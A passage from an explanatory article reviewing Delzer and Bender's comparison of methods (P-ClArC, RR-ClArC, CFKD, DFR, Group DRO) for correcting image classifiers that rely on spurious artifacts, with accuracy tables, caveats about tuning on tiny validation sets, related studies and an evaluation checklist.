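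The methods also differ in the images they need. DFR and Group DRO need examples from all four groups. The ClArC methods need only one class that contains images both with and without the artifact, and CFKD can work even if the minority groups are empty. In ISIC2019, for example, colourful band-aids appear only in images of moles. There are no melanomas with such band-aids to reweight, but an engineer can still compute a vector from the mole images with and without band-aids.

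### Five image tasks

| Dataset | Task | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell dark from bright small squares | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Recognise a smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Recognise blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Find breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Tell primordial from growing ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

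Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 2% of class A and 98% of class B have the artifact, which leaves two minority groups of eight training and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, half of class A and 2% of class B have it, which leaves one minority group of that size. Background brightness and watermark opacity vary continuously, so Delzer and Bender split each at its midpoint to get yes/no labels.

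The Follicles dataset has 1,507 images and a naturally occurring correlation between follicle size and class. About 83% of the primordial follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large, but the valid criterion for telling them apart is the number of layers of granulosa cells around the egg.

The team trained one ResNet-18 on each dataset and applied every correction to that model. They measured average group accuracy (the mean across the four groups) and worst-group accuracy (the lowest of the four). On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected model classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. But on test images, its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%, so it was classifying the background.

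### Results with true group labels

The table gives average group accuracy on test images, in percent. For these results, the methods that need group labels received the true ones. The last row is the mean of the nine results.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
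| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
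| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the methods based on explanations (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD came first on six of the nine tasks and was the only method with a substantial gain on CelebA Blond. P-ClArC gained less on average than RR-ClArC but improved the model on every task.

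P-ClArC has less of an advantage in worst-group accuracy. Its mean over the nine tasks is 47.9%, about the same as Group DRO's 48.4%. RR-ClArC reaches 60.5% and CFKD 63.4%, compared with 22.3% for the uncorrected models.

The ranking also depends heavily on the synthetic images and the celebrity photographs. Averaged over the three medical tasks, all five methods have an average group accuracy between 75.9% and 79.3%. CFKD has the highest, but it also has the lowest mean worst-group accuracy, at 49.6%, while Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are all between 63% and 66%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The team could not find the cause, partly because only a pathologist could judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic.

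Some of the conditions favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network that the team had trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave CFKD information that no other method received. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, and both authors worked on a later paper about it, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). In practice the teacher would usually be a person. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a trial with a human teacher on the follicle images, with three rounds of 100 altered images each. Before the trial, the altered images mainly showed follicles of a different size. Afterwards, the generative model tried to remove granulosa cells to make a growing follicle look primordial, which suggests that the classifier had started to use the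 valid feature. The paper reports no accuracy for this trial because there was no unbiased data to measure it on.

The two older methods, DFR and Group DRO, were at a disadvantage in this comparison. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that all methods would have the same data. That gave DFR only 32 images for most tasks, and the network usually classified nearly all of them correctly beforehand, so DFR had little error to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially got 81.6% of them right, DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

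P-ClArC, in contrast, received more training than usual. The team fine-tuned the later layers for up to 25 epochs after inserting the projection, so these scores don't measure the effect of the projection alone.

### Which vector the team used

The P-ClArC and RR-ClArC scores above can't be credited to class means, because they don't all come from the same kind of CAV. Delzer and Bender tuned the choice between a pattern-CAV and an SVM's filter-CAV along with the other settings. For each dataset, they kept the combination with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images.

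The team compared the two vectors within P-ClArC and reports that pattern-CAVs were better most of the time, but gives no table of this comparison. It gives numbers only for Follicles, where the SVM vector chosen on validation gave 76.6% on the test images. A pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%. This agrees with the theory, but it is a single comparison on about 150 test images.

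The number of images used to compute the vector also varied. Both sets of images came from one class, so in the symmetric version one set had only eight images. By the earlier error formula, the sampling error of each entry in the vector is then about $0.36s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the asymmetric version, class A has 200 training images with the artifact and 200 without, so the error is $0.10s$.

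### Group labels from SpRAy

True group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine tasks. Each cell below gives average group accuracy, first with true labels and then with SpRAy labels. CFKD needs no group labels, so its results are the same in both cases.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
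|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

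P-ClArC still improved all five models. RR-ClArC lost more than ten points on two tasks, and on Follicles it scored below the uncorrected model's 72.5%.

Even these results overstate how well SpRAy works, because the team drew the clusters by hand in two-dimensional plots, knowing which artifact they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images the team assigned to one minority group belonged there. On CelebA Blond, the heatmaps grouped by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, a black bar that occurred in only one class by chance stood out more than the colour cast. The bar and the backgrounds may be real shortcuts, but the team could not check because nobody had labelled them.

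This dependence on labels limits every method in the study except CFKD, which instead needs someone to judge thousands of altered images. The ClArC methods need fewer labels than Group DRO because a representative subset is enough to compute the vector. But tuning them as Delzer and Bender did also requires group labels for the validation images.

### Tuning with two validation images

For P-ClArC, the team searched over 13 positions for the projection, two classes to compute the vector from, two kinds of CAV and three ways of pooling the activations, for up to 156 combinations. For RR-ClArC, they also searched over two forms of the penalty and penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 million.

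With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A poor setting that classifies 30% of the group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If all 156 combinations were that poor, about 14 of them would, on average, score perfectly in the group. A good setting that classifies 80% correctly would miss at least one of the two images 36% of the time. Searching over more layers or penalty weights makes it more likely that a setting is selected by chance.

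In the experiments, the model that did best in validation was not always the best on the test images. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC worked best at layer 6 on the test images but at layer 1 on the validation images. With SpRAy labels on symmetric CelebA Smiling, the twelfth-ranked RR-ClArC model would have done about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels, while the top-ranked model did much worse.

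Squares gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, because SpRAy mislabelled fewer than ten of the 1,000 images in either version. Switching from true to SpRAy labels still changed RR-ClArC's result by 7.2 points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC's by 9.0 points on the asymmetric one. These changes are larger than the mean difference of 3.7 points between the two methods, so the study is only weak evidence that RR-ClArC is better than P-ClArC.

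Reliably choosing a layer or penalty weight takes far more minority images. For an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 32 points with two images, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 84. If the artifact is a ruler or a timestamp, an engineer can create these images by inserting it into validation images of the other class. This isn't possible for gender or follicle size, so it is safer there to fix most settings in advance, for example by using a pattern-CAV and trying only two or three layers.

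There may also be no single layer that suits every image. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) removed a visual cue from images, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer in turn, they replaced the original image's activations at the cue's position with those from the edited version, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction disappeared. The replacement worked in earlier layers but stopped working at a depth that varied between images, because the cue's influence had spread to other positions. This is a problem for corrections that act only at the artifact's position. P-ClArC acts on the whole activation, so the finding does not rule out applying its projection in a late layer.

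### Results from other teams

Other comparisons are less favourable to projection. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) proposes a way to edit a model's weights and uses two ClArC methods as baselines. P-ClArC narrowed the gap between images with and without the artifact, but reduced clean accuracy to what the paper calls "unacceptable levels". A-ClArC reduced accuracy on both kinds of image. Researchers who propose a new method may spend less effort tuning the baselines, but Bareeva and colleagues found similar damage from P-ClArC on images of skin lesions.

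*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares projection with retraining on counterfactual images, for a small classifier on top of a large pretrained network. On a measure of improvement called gain, projection scored 53.4 and retraining 84.7 on the Square dataset. On CelebA-Blond, the scores were 22.6 and 70.6. The paper attributes the difference to the pretrained network spreading a concept over several redundant directions, so that removing one leaves the others. However, the direction removed came from a learned dictionary and was not a class-mean vector. By the theorem in *LEACE*, projecting out a class-mean vector would have prevented any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

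In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues report better results on medical images. P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and a method that penalises relevance in the artifact's region all raised accuracy on biased test images and kept it high on clean ones. Pahde and colleagues helped develop RR-ClArC, so their tests of it are not independent.

All of these experiments correct for artifacts that the researchers already know about, and Delzer and Bender's datasets were each designed around a single one. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) studied two at once in *MIMM-X*. They trained networks to tell younger from older people in brain scans, with 90% of each age group drawn from one sex and from one of two national studies, then tested them on scans with both correlations reversed. An uncorrected network's accuracy fell from 96.3% on validation images to 27.2% on the reversed set. An earlier method,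 which makes the features used for the prediction independent of one chosen shortcut, reached 45.7%. Extending it to both shortcuts gave 82.8%, and resampling the training images to balance both shortcuts gave 81.9%. None of these methods uses a CAV, but a model corrected with a ruler vector could fail in the same way if it also relies on ink markings.

### A checklist for judging a correction

An engineer can judge a correction by five measurements, each compared with a model that had the same fine-tuning without the correction:

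- Clean accuracy, on test images without the artifact. It should be averaged over the classes, so that the most common diagnosis doesn't dominate.
- Biased accuracy, on the same images with the artifact inserted into every one. The artifact has to go into the pixels, because P-ClArC cancels its own vector if someone adds it to the activations.
- Worst-group accuracy, together with the number of images in that group. With 25 images and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is still 9 points.
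- Artifact relevance, the share of the heatmap that falls on the artifact. For brightness or a colour cast, which have no location, the change in the model's output when the artifact is inserted can take its place.
- Accuracy on images with a second artifact that the correction did not target. If this falls, the model may have replaced one shortcut with another.
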